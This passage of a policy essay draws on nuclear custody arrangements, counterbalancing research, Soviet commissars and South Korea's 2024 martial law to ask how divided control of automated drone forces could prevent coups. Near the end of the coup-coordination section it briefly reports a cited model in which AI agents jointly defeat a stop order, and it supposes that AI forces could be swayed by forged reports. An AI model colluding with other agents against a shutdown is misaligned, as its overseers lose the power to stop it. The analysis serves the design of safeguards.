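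AI may also influence the decision without making it. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that systems outside nuclear command, such as those that analyse satellite images or summarise intelligence, can shape what leaders believe about an attack. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. In September 2025, he saw no evidence that any country intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In February 2026, participants at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) said that AI was already in some components of such systems. Shanahan and the participants may have had different systems in mind, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check.

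One panellist at the roundtable valued the slowness of human channels because it gives governments time to calm a crisis. It also gives people time to object to an illegal order. But none of the AI rules requires a second person to agree with the president.

### What an automated army would inherit

In the terms Torges borrows from nuclear command, the American system has strong integrity and little soundness. A drone army built on the same model would have authenticated orders, coded locks and two officers at every control station. These would make it much harder for a hacker, a captain or a small group of officers to take over the drones. But if the president ordered the drones into the capital, the codes would be valid and the officers would have no recognised power to withhold approval.

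The United States requires a second person at the bottom of the nuclear chain of command, where this mostly takes extra staff. The Air Force keeps two officers on duty around the clock in each of 45 launch centres, and they can turn their keys within minutes of receiving an order. The president's order needs no second approval, which would cause delay and limit the president. Delay is a serious objection when the president may have to retaliate during a missile's thirty-minute flight, but an order to send drones against a parliament has no such deadline.

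## Nuclear weapons that needed two institutions or two governments

The officers who check each other in American nuclear forces all answer to the president. A few arrangements have given the second key to a civilian agency or a foreign government, outside the first holder's chain of command. For twenty years American civilians kept custody of at least some of the country's bombs, and for about four years Britain and the United States each held a key to the same missiles.

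### Civilians with custody of the bomb

From January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians, owned every American atomic bomb. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The armed forces had the aircraft but not the atomic bombs, so they couldn't start a nuclear war on their own. But the president could order the commission to hand over weapons at any time, and it had no right to refuse.

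In 1948 the generals tried to regain custody of the atomic bombs. The Pentagon's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), records their case. General Kenneth Nichols argued that the crews who would use the bombs needed experience handling and repairing them. He also drafted a memorandum saying that command must run unbroken from the president to the fighting units, because a function with "two masters" could fail through simple confusion. This is a serious objection to any divided command, and it applies even if everyone is loyal. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after.

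AEC and military leaders met Truman to discuss custody of the atomic bomb on July 21, 1948, less than a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a diary entry by Defense Secretary James Forrestal, records that AEC chairman David Lilienthal said the bomb was not simply another weapon. Lilienthal's own notes, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), record Army Secretary Kenneth Royall's remark about the money going into atomic weapons: "if we aren't going to use them that doesn't make any sense". Lilienthal thought this performance can't have reassured Truman if he was wondering whether he could trust the military with the bomb.

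Truman refused the transfer. His formal letter cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. He had been blunter at the meeting, where he said that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", according to Lilienthal's diary, as quoted in The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*.

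Civilian custody was weaker at the storage sites than in law. At one of them, Site Baker, 11 AEC employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. Soldiers inspected and maintained the bombs under AEC supervision because the commission didn't have the staff to do it. If the generals had decided to take the bombs, the 11 civilians could have done little except raise the alarm. The alarm would still have been useful, since the seizure would have been plainly illegal and the president would have heard about it.

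### How the commission lost the bombs

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how civilian control of American nuclear weapons ended through many small decisions, each of which gave the military a little more control. In June 1950 Truman let the armed forces have 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training. He then sent other assemblies to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, while the cores stayed with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the United States. In April 1951, during the Korean War, he released nine complete weapons for Guam, and had already decided to do so when he called in the AEC's chairman.

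President Dwight Eisenhower went much further, and in 1953 he began sending cores to join the assemblies overseas. In 1955 he ordered the AEC to keep custody of the most powerful bombs, above 600 kilotons, even when they were at military bases. The commission therefore had to station civilians at bomber bases and on warships, which soon proved impractical at sea. From 1956 it named the commanding officers of the bases and ships as its custodians instead. The AEC still had custody on paper, but its custodians were now the same officers whose access to the bombs they were supposed to control.

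By 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission controlled less than 10% of the stockpile, according to the paper attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a White House document from that year. In 1966 the commission itself proposed handing over the rest, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson agreed in February 1967.

Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the decline. The Soviet Union had the bomb, so speed mattered more. Later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, either because they trusted the military more or because they thought the battle no longer mattered. And engineers began to seal the nuclear core inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer keep it in a separate building. Wellerstein adds that engineers could have designed the bombs differently if civilian custody had been the priority. An army that wants an outside body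 to hold part of each drone would likewise have to ask for this before the manufacturer settles the design.

### The Thor missiles in Britain

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use the atomic bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and Britain consented to its use against Japan. But the United States needed nothing physical from Britain to drop a bomb. By early 1946 the promise to obtain consent had become a promise to consult, and in 1948 the two governments annulled the agreement. In 1950 Truman told the British prime minister only that he wished to keep him informed.

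Britain had more control over the Thor missiles, sixty of which stood at bases in eastern England. Each had a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain owned and operated the missiles, the United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads, and a launch was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". Ministers wanted a visible safeguard partly because the Labour opposition was attacking them over American nuclear operations on British soil. During the negotiations, they asked for a clause that "would at least appear" to give Britain some physical control over any later missiles on American bases.

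*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains how the dual key worked. A launch order had to reach each squadron by two routes, one from the Air Ministry through the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command and the other from the US Strategic Air Command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either officer could prevent a nuclear strike by refusing.

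The British veto was harder to override than the American one. Only one American took part in a launch, and he couldn't have fired a missile without the RAF crew. A determined crew might have launched one without him, because Thor never had permissive action links. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile when he leaned on the American keyway, and engineers then had to correct the fault in every Thor. Another launch officer recalled that working out ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". Twigge and Scott found no suggestion that any crew meant to bypass the key.

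Britain's veto was real, but it covered only 60 Thor missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy promised to speak to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, before any drastic action, but the head of the Foreign Office warned ministers that this didn't mean Kennedy would consult them. Even if Britain had kept every Thor on the ground, the United States could have gone to war without them, since it had about 5,000 warheads able to reach the Soviet Union.

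The dual key also applied only to firing the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 missiles to within 15 minutes of launch, apparently without consulting the American authorities. He had the power to do so, and the missiles were normally kept not far from that state. But American leaders were treating the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of Moscow's intentions, and Soviet leaders could have interpreted the readiness of the missiles in England the same way. A rule for drones that required a second approval only to open fire would let one commander surround a parliament with them.

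Joint control had meant a longer delay under the original plan, which kept the warheads in storage until a crisis. Getting the missiles ready would take 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an American air base in Suffolk, and 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Swihart (1959), in *Operational Status of THORS*, a US government memorandum, reports an American general's view that the RAF's real worry was a British regulation against moving nuclear warheads by road.

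In May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the launch time to 15 minutes. The American secretary of state was warned that "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain and the United States had given up separate storage as a safeguard but kept the second key, which added very little delay because fuelling, checking and raising the missile took up most of the 15 minutes.

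Britain decided to retire Thor in July 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, and the last missiles left in August 1963. It made that decision because the missiles were vulnerable and expensive, not because of the dual key. Thor stood above ground, took 15 minutes to launch and would probably not have survived a Soviet first strike, and the defence minister thought it cost too much for what it did. Twenty years later, when the United States prepared to base cruise missiles in Britain, a peer asked what a similar dual-key arrangement would cost. The government answered that it would cost about £1 billion to provide 160 missiles, plus tens of millions a year (Hansard, 1983). It didn't buy them, and the missiles that arrived in November 1983 had no British key.

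Britain relied instead on a political understanding that any use of American bases in an emergency would be a joint decision. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of that agreement, reports that Macmillan and Eisenhower had agreed the consultation procedure in June 1958 and that later leaders renewed it. A prime minister could therefore object, but no British officer at the base held anything needed to launch the missile.

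### American bombs on allied aircraft

Something like the dual key still exists in NATO's nuclear sharing. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States stores about 100 bombs in Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Exercise And Base Upgrades* places them at six bases in five countries. Several allies supply aircraft and pilots that could drop these bombs in a war. In peacetime the United States keeps the bombs, and NATO describes American control and custody of them as "absolute".

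An allied pilot can't use an American nuclear bomb unless the United States releases it, and an allied government can refuse to let its aircraft fly. Both governments must therefore agree to an attack by allied aircraft. But the United States could load the same bomb onto its own aircraft or fire a missile from a submarine, so an ally can refuse to take part in an attack but can't prevent it. All NATO members except France also consult on nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, but NATO's description of the group doesn't mention any allied veto over the American president.

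The arrangement has lasted since the 1950s and may soon grow. Britain plans to buy 12 American F-35As and take part from the early 2030s. In June, The Aviationist (2026) relayed a report that the United States was open to including more countries, and that Poland and the Baltic states were particularly interested. International law helps to keep the American key in place, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from transferring control of their weapons to states that have none (NATO, 2020).

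### India, Pakistan and China

India appears to have kept something close to the AEC's system for much longer than the United States did. Outside experts have generally reported that civilian scientists hold the nuclear cores and the armed forces hold the missiles and aircraft, though no official Indian document confirms this division in detail. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, write that India has long been assumed to keep its warheads separate from its launchers, but they think this may be changing. India has begun to send a submarine on patrol and to seal missiles in canisters, which suggests that the warheads may already be inside. They estimate that India may have put a few of its roughly 190 warheads on the submarine.

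Political control is better documented. In January 2003 the Indian government announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It did not say whether the prime minister needs the other members' agreement. The scientists and the generals both answer to the prime minister's government. Separating them therefore makes it hard for either group to act alone, but it doesn't stop the prime minister from ordering both to act.

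Pakistan also gives the decision to a committee, the National Command Authority, in which ministers sit with the heads of the armed forces. Officials have said that it seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one. The committee was a weak check at first, because General Pervez Musharraf created it in February 2000, four months after taking power in a coup, and most of its members depended on him. Parliament put it into law in 2010, with the prime minister as chairman. Pakistan's history of coups gives reason to doubt that a civilian chairman could do much against a united army, though this is an inference. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army further by creating a new commander for the country's nuclear forces, who must come from the army and whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation.

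China's constitution gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission overall responsibility for the commission's work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) interprets this "Chairman Responsibility System" to mean that the chairman alone can order a nuclear launch. That interpretation is reasonable, but China has not published its launch procedure. Xi Jinping is the chairman and also leads the Communist Party.

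China is thought to store most of its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, of which perhaps 34 at most were with operational forces. A rogue missile brigade would have to obtain warheads from elsewhere before it could use them. But the same man commands both the storage sites and the brigades, so keeping them apart protects against his subordinates acting without his approval, not against his own misuse of the weapons.

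### A third officer on submarine B-59

On October 27, 1962, the day that Cross put the Thors on alert, American warships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba, unaware that it carried one nuclear torpedo. The submarine's batteries were running down, the air inside was hot and foul, and it had lost contact with Moscow. The warships dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface, but the charges sounded like an attack to the men inside.

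In the popular version of what followed, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, were in favour, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused and so prevented a nuclear war.

The witnesses' accounts are less clear-cut. Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, recalled that Savitsky lost his temper, shouted that the war might already have begun, and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. He did not describe a vote of two against one. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order to ready the torpedo.

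Arkhipov gave his own account in 1997, the year before he died, and he also did not mention a vote. He described a later moment, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired past them. Arkhipov thought a captain in that position could easily have dived, believing that war had broken out.

The evidence for the rule that three officers had to agree also comes from recollection rather than a published order. The submarines' formal instructions apparently required permission from Moscow, and the captains later disagreed about what their superiors had told them in person before they sailed. But B-59 could not reach Moscow, and by most accounts no coded lock would have stopped its crew from firing.

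Arkhipov was on B-59 partly by luck. As chief of staff of the brigade to which the mission's four submarines belonged, he had to travel on one of them. If he had sailed on a different boat, Savitsky would have had only his own subordinates to consult. Arkhipov held the same naval rank as Savitsky, who could not easily dismiss his views, and he was respected for his conduct in a reactor accident on another submarine the year before. He was not an independent authority, since he served in the same navy and would have shared any false belief that war had begun, but he seems to have contributed a second opinion from someone who was not afraid of the captain. If Orlov is right, discussion on B-59 led the officers away from a disastrous order, whereas in the bribery experiments it mostly led pairs of officials towards a corrupt deal.

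### Why some of these checks lasted

Time pressure explains much of what happened to separate storage. Truman could leave the bombs with civilians because in 1948 an atomic attack would have taken days or weeks to prepare anyway. By the 1960s, according to the Pentagon history, the time for decisions had fallen from hours to minutes. India and China have had less need to hurry, since both have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and could retaliate later. But a country that keeps its warheads in a few stores risks losing them all in one attack, which gives both countries a reason to move some warheads to submarines or missiles.

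Each check also depended on whether the stronger party benefited from it. The United States has always wanted to stop its allies from using American bombs on their own, so it has protected its own key in Europe for seventy years. No president after Truman seems to have valued civilian custody as he did, and the AEC could not keep the bombs without a president's support. The commissioners' protection from dismissal didn't help them, because the president could sign an order to deliver the weapons without dismissing anyone.

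A country could apply this to autonomous weapons by having an agency outside the army hold something that armed drones need to operate in the country's own cities, such as the signing key for those areas. The agency would need its own staff and guards at every site, because 11 civilians among 500 soldiers couldn't stop the soldiers from taking the key. It would also need a law barring the president acting alone, or the commander on the spot, from taking over the key, even temporarily. Otherwise, a drone commander would probably be designated as the agency's custodian in the first serious emergency.

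## Rival armed forces as protection against coups

A ruler who fears the army can keep a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the regular military's command, so that one force can resist another's coup. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Forethought's proposal to place weapons under different officers is similar, because a plotter who controls one part of the armed forces still has to deal with the rest. Enough rulers have tried counterbalancing for researchers to compare the results.

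### How Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria divided their forces

James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described three such systems in a 1999 article on coup-proofing, the wider set of measures rulers take to prevent coups. Rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted communities. They also ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, and each kept a parallel military. The Saudi National Guard recruited from tribes loyal to the royal family and had its own chain of command outside the defence ministry. Iraq had the Republican Guard, and when that grew into a large fighting force, Saddam Hussein relied on a smaller Special Republican Guard to protect Baghdad.

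Quinlivan pointed out that a parallel force can be much smaller than the army because it only has to hold off the units that could reach the palace and the ministries before help arrives. The hypothetical general who needed 3,000 drones to hold the capital would find 1,000 hostile drones beside the parliament a bigger obstacle than 5,000 at the border.

Syria's parallel force itself became a danger. President Hafez al-Assad had put his brother Rifaat in command of the Defence Companies, an elite force around Damascus. When Hafez fell seriously ill in November 1983, Rifaat tried to take power, and early the next year his troops faced other units in the streets of the capital. Hafez recovered, persuaded his brother to back down, and later sent him abroad and cut the force to a fraction of its size.

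### What the coup statistics show

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has carried out the most detailed tests of whether counterbalancing works. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents her dataset of state security forces from 1960 to 2010. It covers 110 countries and draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, media stories and other sources (De Bruin, 2021, *6+1 Questions*). For each force, she recorded who supervised it, how the state staffed and equipped it, and where it was deployed. To be a counterweight, a force must report to the government separately from the military and have access to the places that a coup would target (interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*).

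De Bruin's 2018 article combined an earlier version of these data with 16 case studies. Its main result, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*, was that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, confirmed this. Of the 16 attempts, 12 failed and 4 succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Military strength was only weakly related to either counterbalancing or coup success, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

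Counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts, however. Countries were more likely to have one in the year after they created a new counterweight. De Bruin attributes this to soldiers' resentment of a rival that takes their money and status. Officers who overthrew Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966 complained that his guard regiment was better equipped than the army. Mali's Modibo Keïta built up a popular militia and was overthrown in 1968. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police instead, and both stayed in power.

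The statistics only partly match these cases. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Nkrumah's guard may therefore have been unusually provocative. The new forces may also not be the cause of the attempts. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a guard in response, and the plotters may then act as they had always intended. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule this out.

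A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly chance of losing power is 2%. Suppose also that a rival force would cut the success rate to 30%. If the chance of an attempt stays at 4%, the chance of losing power falls to 1.2%. But if creating the force doubles the chance of an attempt to 8% in the first year, the chance of losing power that year rises to 2.4%, which is higher than it would have been without the force.

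Other researchers are more sceptical. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that coup-proofing gives rulers more time in office but leaves the general risk of a coup high. Reviewing De Bruin's book, Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He also asked how the results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. Both views are consistent with De Bruin's finding that counterbalancing doesn't deter coup attempts, so the disagreement is mainly about how much it helps rulers when an attempt comes.

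This protection also endangers everyone else, because a coup that meets armed resistance can turn into a war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but that a counterweight makes it more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. The first, in 1963, deposed the president without bloodshed. In 1965, rebel army units tried to bring him back, and an elite force with its own tanks fought them. The former dictator's family had created that force to watch the army. The rebels armed civilians, fighting spread through the capital, and within days the United States had sent in troops.

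### What officers expect other officers to do

Resistance from one force can also change what everyone else does. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh reconstructed ten coup attempts in Ghana from interviews with participants and compared them with attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most officers care more about avoiding a battle within the army and not being on the losing side than about getting a particular government.

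Suppose an officer gains 1 from joining a successful coup and loses 3 from joining a failed one. Joining is worthwhile only if the officer thinks the chance of success is above 75%. If a thousand such officers all think the chance is 70%, none of them join and the coup fails. If a radio announcement raises their estimate to 80%, they all join and it succeeds, although only their beliefs have changed. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it explains why plotters so often head for the broadcasting station.

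Singh also found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. About two-thirds of the attempts led by top commanders succeeded, compared with roughly four in ten led by middle-ranking officers and under a third of those led by the lowest ranks. Generals can summon other commanders to a meeting and tell them that the matter is settled. But even generals can fail to convince other officers. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but they looked nervous at a televised press conference, and state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Officers who had been waiting to see who would win began to doubt that the plotters would.

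De Bruin's case studies are compatible with Singh's account, even though she found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate. She is referring to coordination among the plotters before the coup, whereas Singh is mostly concerned with everyone else's expectations once it has begun. Members of a presidential guard expect a new regime to disband or demote them, so they fight, and the fighting makes other officers doubt that the coup will succeed.

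Obedient drones don't wait to see which side is winning, and they don't hesitate to fire on other drones from the same army. Only their commanders take part in the coordination game Singh describes. If ten officers each command 1,000 drones, a plotter has ten people to convince, and could call each of them in a few minutes. A false report of victory might therefore work faster than in a human army. But an officer who decides to resist can do so at once with all 1,000 drones, without worrying that troops will refuse to fight their comrades. Coups could become harder to win by bluffing and more likely to end in a battle.

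More capable AI systems might predict what other forces will do. If both forces ran copies of the same model and received the same reports, they would probably reach the same conclusion, and a single forged message could bring both over to the plotters. It would be safer to give the drones that guard a parliament a fixed rule to resist any unauthorised force, whoever seems to be winning. Plotters who knew of the rule would gain nothing by announcing that the coup had already succeeded. But a fixed rule could also start a battle if the drones misidentified a convoy, so someone outside both forces would need the power to order them to stop.

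The two forces could also work together, like the AI agents in Sahoo and Shenk's model that jointly defeat a stop order. One remedy Sahoo and Shenk suggest is a rule that bars an agent from exploiting a condition it created.

### What divided forces lose in war

Duplicate forces require money and trained people. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterbalancing weakens a country's military by redirecting important resources. The second force may also be unavailable when the country needs it. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, expects coup-proofing to cause the most trouble when a leader is afraid to send the protective units away from the capital, because rebels elsewhere then face a weaker opponent.

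In a 2011 study, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt examined how dividing ground forces affected battlefield performance in wars between states from 1967 to 1999. To measure how evenly a country divided its forces, they squared each organisation's share of the troops, added the squares and divided 1 by the total. A country with 80,000 soldiers in its army and 20,000 in a guard scores 1 ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5. A country with two equal forces scores 2, and one with a single army scores 1. Pilster and Böhmelt found that the more a country divided its forces relative to its opponent, the lower its ratio of enemy losses to its own.

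This is an association across a limited number of wars, and governments that fear coups may have poor armies for other reasons. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge looked more closely, comparing North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq on how they promoted officers, trained troops, arranged command and let units share information. South Vietnam often promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and discouraged commanders from cooperating. North Vietnam, whose leaders had less to fear from their officers, did much less of this and fought better with fewer resources.

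The battle of Ap Bac in January 1963 shows the effect of divided command. South Vietnamese troops, with helicopters and armoured vehicles, outnumbered about 350 Viet Cong fighters by roughly four to one. The local Civil Guard battalions answered to the province chief, a political ally of the president, not to the army division leading the attack. When the division asked him to send his men forward, he held them back. The Viet Cong shot down five helicopters and escaped during the night.

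Iraq is an especially useful case because its military practices changed during a war while its dictator stayed the same. Saddam Hussein's fear of his officers contributed to years of poor performance against Iran. After serious defeats in 1986, he promoted more officers on merit, allowed large-scale training and gave commanders more freedom, mostly in the Republican Guard and a few regular units. In April 1988 these forces retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days. Iraq also used nerve gas, and Iran was exhausted by then, so these changes don't explain the whole improvement.

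Automated forces would avoid some of these problems. A government doesn't have to promote drones for loyalty, and it can give the drones in two rival forces the same flying skills. But the forces would still need separate headquarters, and would probably restrict the data they shared, since a common network would give an attacker a way into both. An enemy aircraft could then cross from one force's area into the other's before anyone passed on a warning.

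### The Red Army's commissars

The Soviet Red Army tried something closer to joint approval within each unit. When Leon Trotsky was building the army in 1918, he depended on thousands of former tsarist officers, whom the Communist Party did not trust. He attached a political commissar to each commander, and both had to sign orders. In the terms used for key holders, this was a 2-of-2 rule at each headquarters.

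The party moved towards single command from the mid-1920s, as it gained officers of its own. Joseph Stalin brought dual command back in 1937, while he was purging the army, and dropped it in August 1940 after heavy losses in the war against Finland. He restored it on July 16, 1941, less than four weeks after Germany invaded. Whole armies were collapsing or surrendering, and Stalin wanted someone beside each commander who would share responsibility for the fighting and report signs of disloyalty.

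Dual command slowed decisions and made it unclear who was responsible for them. A commander who wanted to retreat needed the agreement of a commissar, who might know little about tactics and could report the request as cowardice. The same problem arose above unit level. In Crimea in May 1942, Stalin's representative was Lev Mekhlis, the head of the army's political administration, who repeatedly interfered with the commander, General Dmitry Kozlov. A smaller German force broke through, and the Soviets lost more than 160,000 men in under two weeks. Mekhlis tried to blame Kozlov, but Stalin rebuked Mekhlis for acting as an outside observer with no responsibility for the front.

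The government ended dual command on October 9, 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. Commissars became deputies to the commanders, without an equal say over orders, and many retrained as officers. Six weeks later the Red Army surrounded the German forces at Stalingrad. It had also gained experienced commanders, better planning and many more tanks, so nobody can say how much single command contributed. But even Stalin, who was exceptionally afraid of disloyalty, gave up the commissars' veto, which had delayed operations, when the country's survival was at stake. He kept the surveillance, with secret police officers in the units who reported separately to Moscow.

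Commissars could help stop a general from marching on Moscow because they were independent of the commanders beside them. But they had no protection if they refused an illegal order from Stalin, who could have any of them shot. The rule requiring their approval was also far too broad, since it covered crossing a river as well as marching on the capital.

### Protecting the ruler or protecting the state

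Rulers use counterbalancing to protect themselves from the army. Distributed control is also meant to protect the state from the ruler, but the research offers much less evidence about that. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides a list of coups that many researchers use, and it counts attempts to remove the sitting executive. If a president sends a loyal guard to close parliament, the event doesn't count as a coup because nobody is trying to remove the executive. If the army later tries to oust that president and the guard stops it, the army's attempt counts as a failed coup. De Bruin says her book is about traditional military coups, not self-coups.

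In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that they succeeded more often when plotters captured the leader, and that plotters were less likely to capture a leader who already had a presidential guard. Such a guard is good protection for a lawful president facing a military plot, but it also gives a president planning an executive coup a force near the capital that is loyal to one person and doesn't depend on the regular army's consent. De Bruin also notes research showing that coup-proofing can give security forces incentives to repress civilians.

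Pilster and Böhmelt's measure also doesn't account for who commands each force. Two equal drone forces score 2 whether one answers to the president and the other to an independent authority, or both answer to the president. If both answer to the president, a president who wanted to occupy parliament would face no rival force.

De Bruin's finding about resistance seems to apply to executive coups if the force depends on parliament instead of the ruler. Her counterweights fight because they expect to lose their position if the ruler falls. A force whose commander was chosen by parliament, and which parliament paid for, would have a similar reason to resist an executive coup, because the commander would lose the post if the president abolished parliament. Few, if any, of the forces in her data had this incentive, so this is a prediction from her mechanism, not something she observed. The force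 would also have to be in the capital already, under commanders the president couldn't order elsewhere.

Dividing an automated force would also provoke the resentment that new forces do, since generals would dislike losing half of their drones to a rival. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on recent work showing that the success of coup-proofing depends on its timing. This supports writing divided command into the contracts for an automated force, before any general commands all of it.

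The risk of civil war may be the strongest argument for preferring shared approval to rival forces. A second drone army can stop the first only by fighting it or credibly threatening to, probably in a crowded city. An independent authority can keep the drones on the ground without any fighting by withholding its signature, provided nobody has found a way around the signature check. A country that doubted its signature checks might still want a small rival force in reserve, but it would have to accept some risk that the two forces would one day fight.

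## South Korea, December 2024: an order that troops were slow to carry out

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, the country's parliament. The Assembly can lift martial law by a majority vote, and it did so about two and a half hours later, before any soldier entered the chamber. Yoon's executive coup failed partly because the people carrying it out were slow, which suggests that a country might lose a safeguard against such coups if machines replaced them.

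### The night of December 3

South Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law. Yoon called 11 ministers to his office shortly before his broadcast, but several of them testified that he only informed them of his decision (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Most of the ministers reportedly objected. The meeting lasted about five minutes, nobody countersigned the declaration, and Yoon announced it on television at 22:27.

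Three minutes later the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, gave senior commanders their orders by video and threatened to punish anyone who disobeyed. The defence ministry later counted about 1,580 troops, 107 vehicles and 12 helicopters in the whole operation. Special forces and units of the Capital Defense Command, which protects Seoul, went to the Assembly. Smaller groups went to three sites linked to the National Election Commission, because Yoon alleged fraud in the April election that his party had lost. Ten soldiers entered the commission's headquarters, 130 went to a training centre and 47 to an office in Seoul.

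The helicopters needed permission to cross the restricted airspace over the capital. From 22:48 the Capital Defense Command turned down several requests because it didn't know the purpose of the flights, and gave permission only at 23:31. Police had closed the Assembly's gates. At 23:25 the army chief, Park An-su, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Legislators began climbing the fence, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, and the opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, who livestreamed his climb.

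The helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:50. Staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, and at about 00:36 some soldiers broke windows and climbed in. The session opened at 00:48. Around that time Yoon ordered two commanders to have the legislators dragged out. At 01:02 all 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to lift martial law. The troops began to withdraw at 01:11, but Yoon did not accept the vote until 04:26.

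The Assembly has 300 members, so the motion needed 151 votes. If the soldiers had kept 40 of the 190 members who voted for it out of the chamber, it would have failed.

### Who complied, who delayed and who refused

Nearly every unit obeyed the order to set out. Most of the resistance came later, when soldiers saw what they were supposed to do.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, told legislators three days later that dragging them out had seemed clearly illegal to him. He said he had forbidden his officers to hand out live ammunition and had told the troops not to enter the chamber. But the court that tried him found that he had taken the leading part in sending special forces into the Assembly to stop the vote, according to a report on the verdict by 최 (2026), *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. Both accounts could be true if Kwak carried out the plan for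 two hours and gave up at the last step.

The same court found that Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, had written a memo the day before about sealing off the Assembly with counter-terrorism troops. Yoon told Lee to have legislators carried out one by one, and Lee passed the order down. But he had also told his soldiers to go unarmed. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, a subordinate of Lee's, testified that he received the order to bring legislators out and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

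Some of the counterintelligence troops on their way to the election commission drove slowly, pulled in at rest stops and ate noodles at a convenience store. One of their senior officers, Jeong Seong-woo, asked the command's lawyers to review the order, objected to his superiors several times and told the troops not to enter any building. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, refused to help arrest politicians, and Yoon dismissed him. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said he had ignored a request to track politicians' phones, but his officers were blocking the gates.

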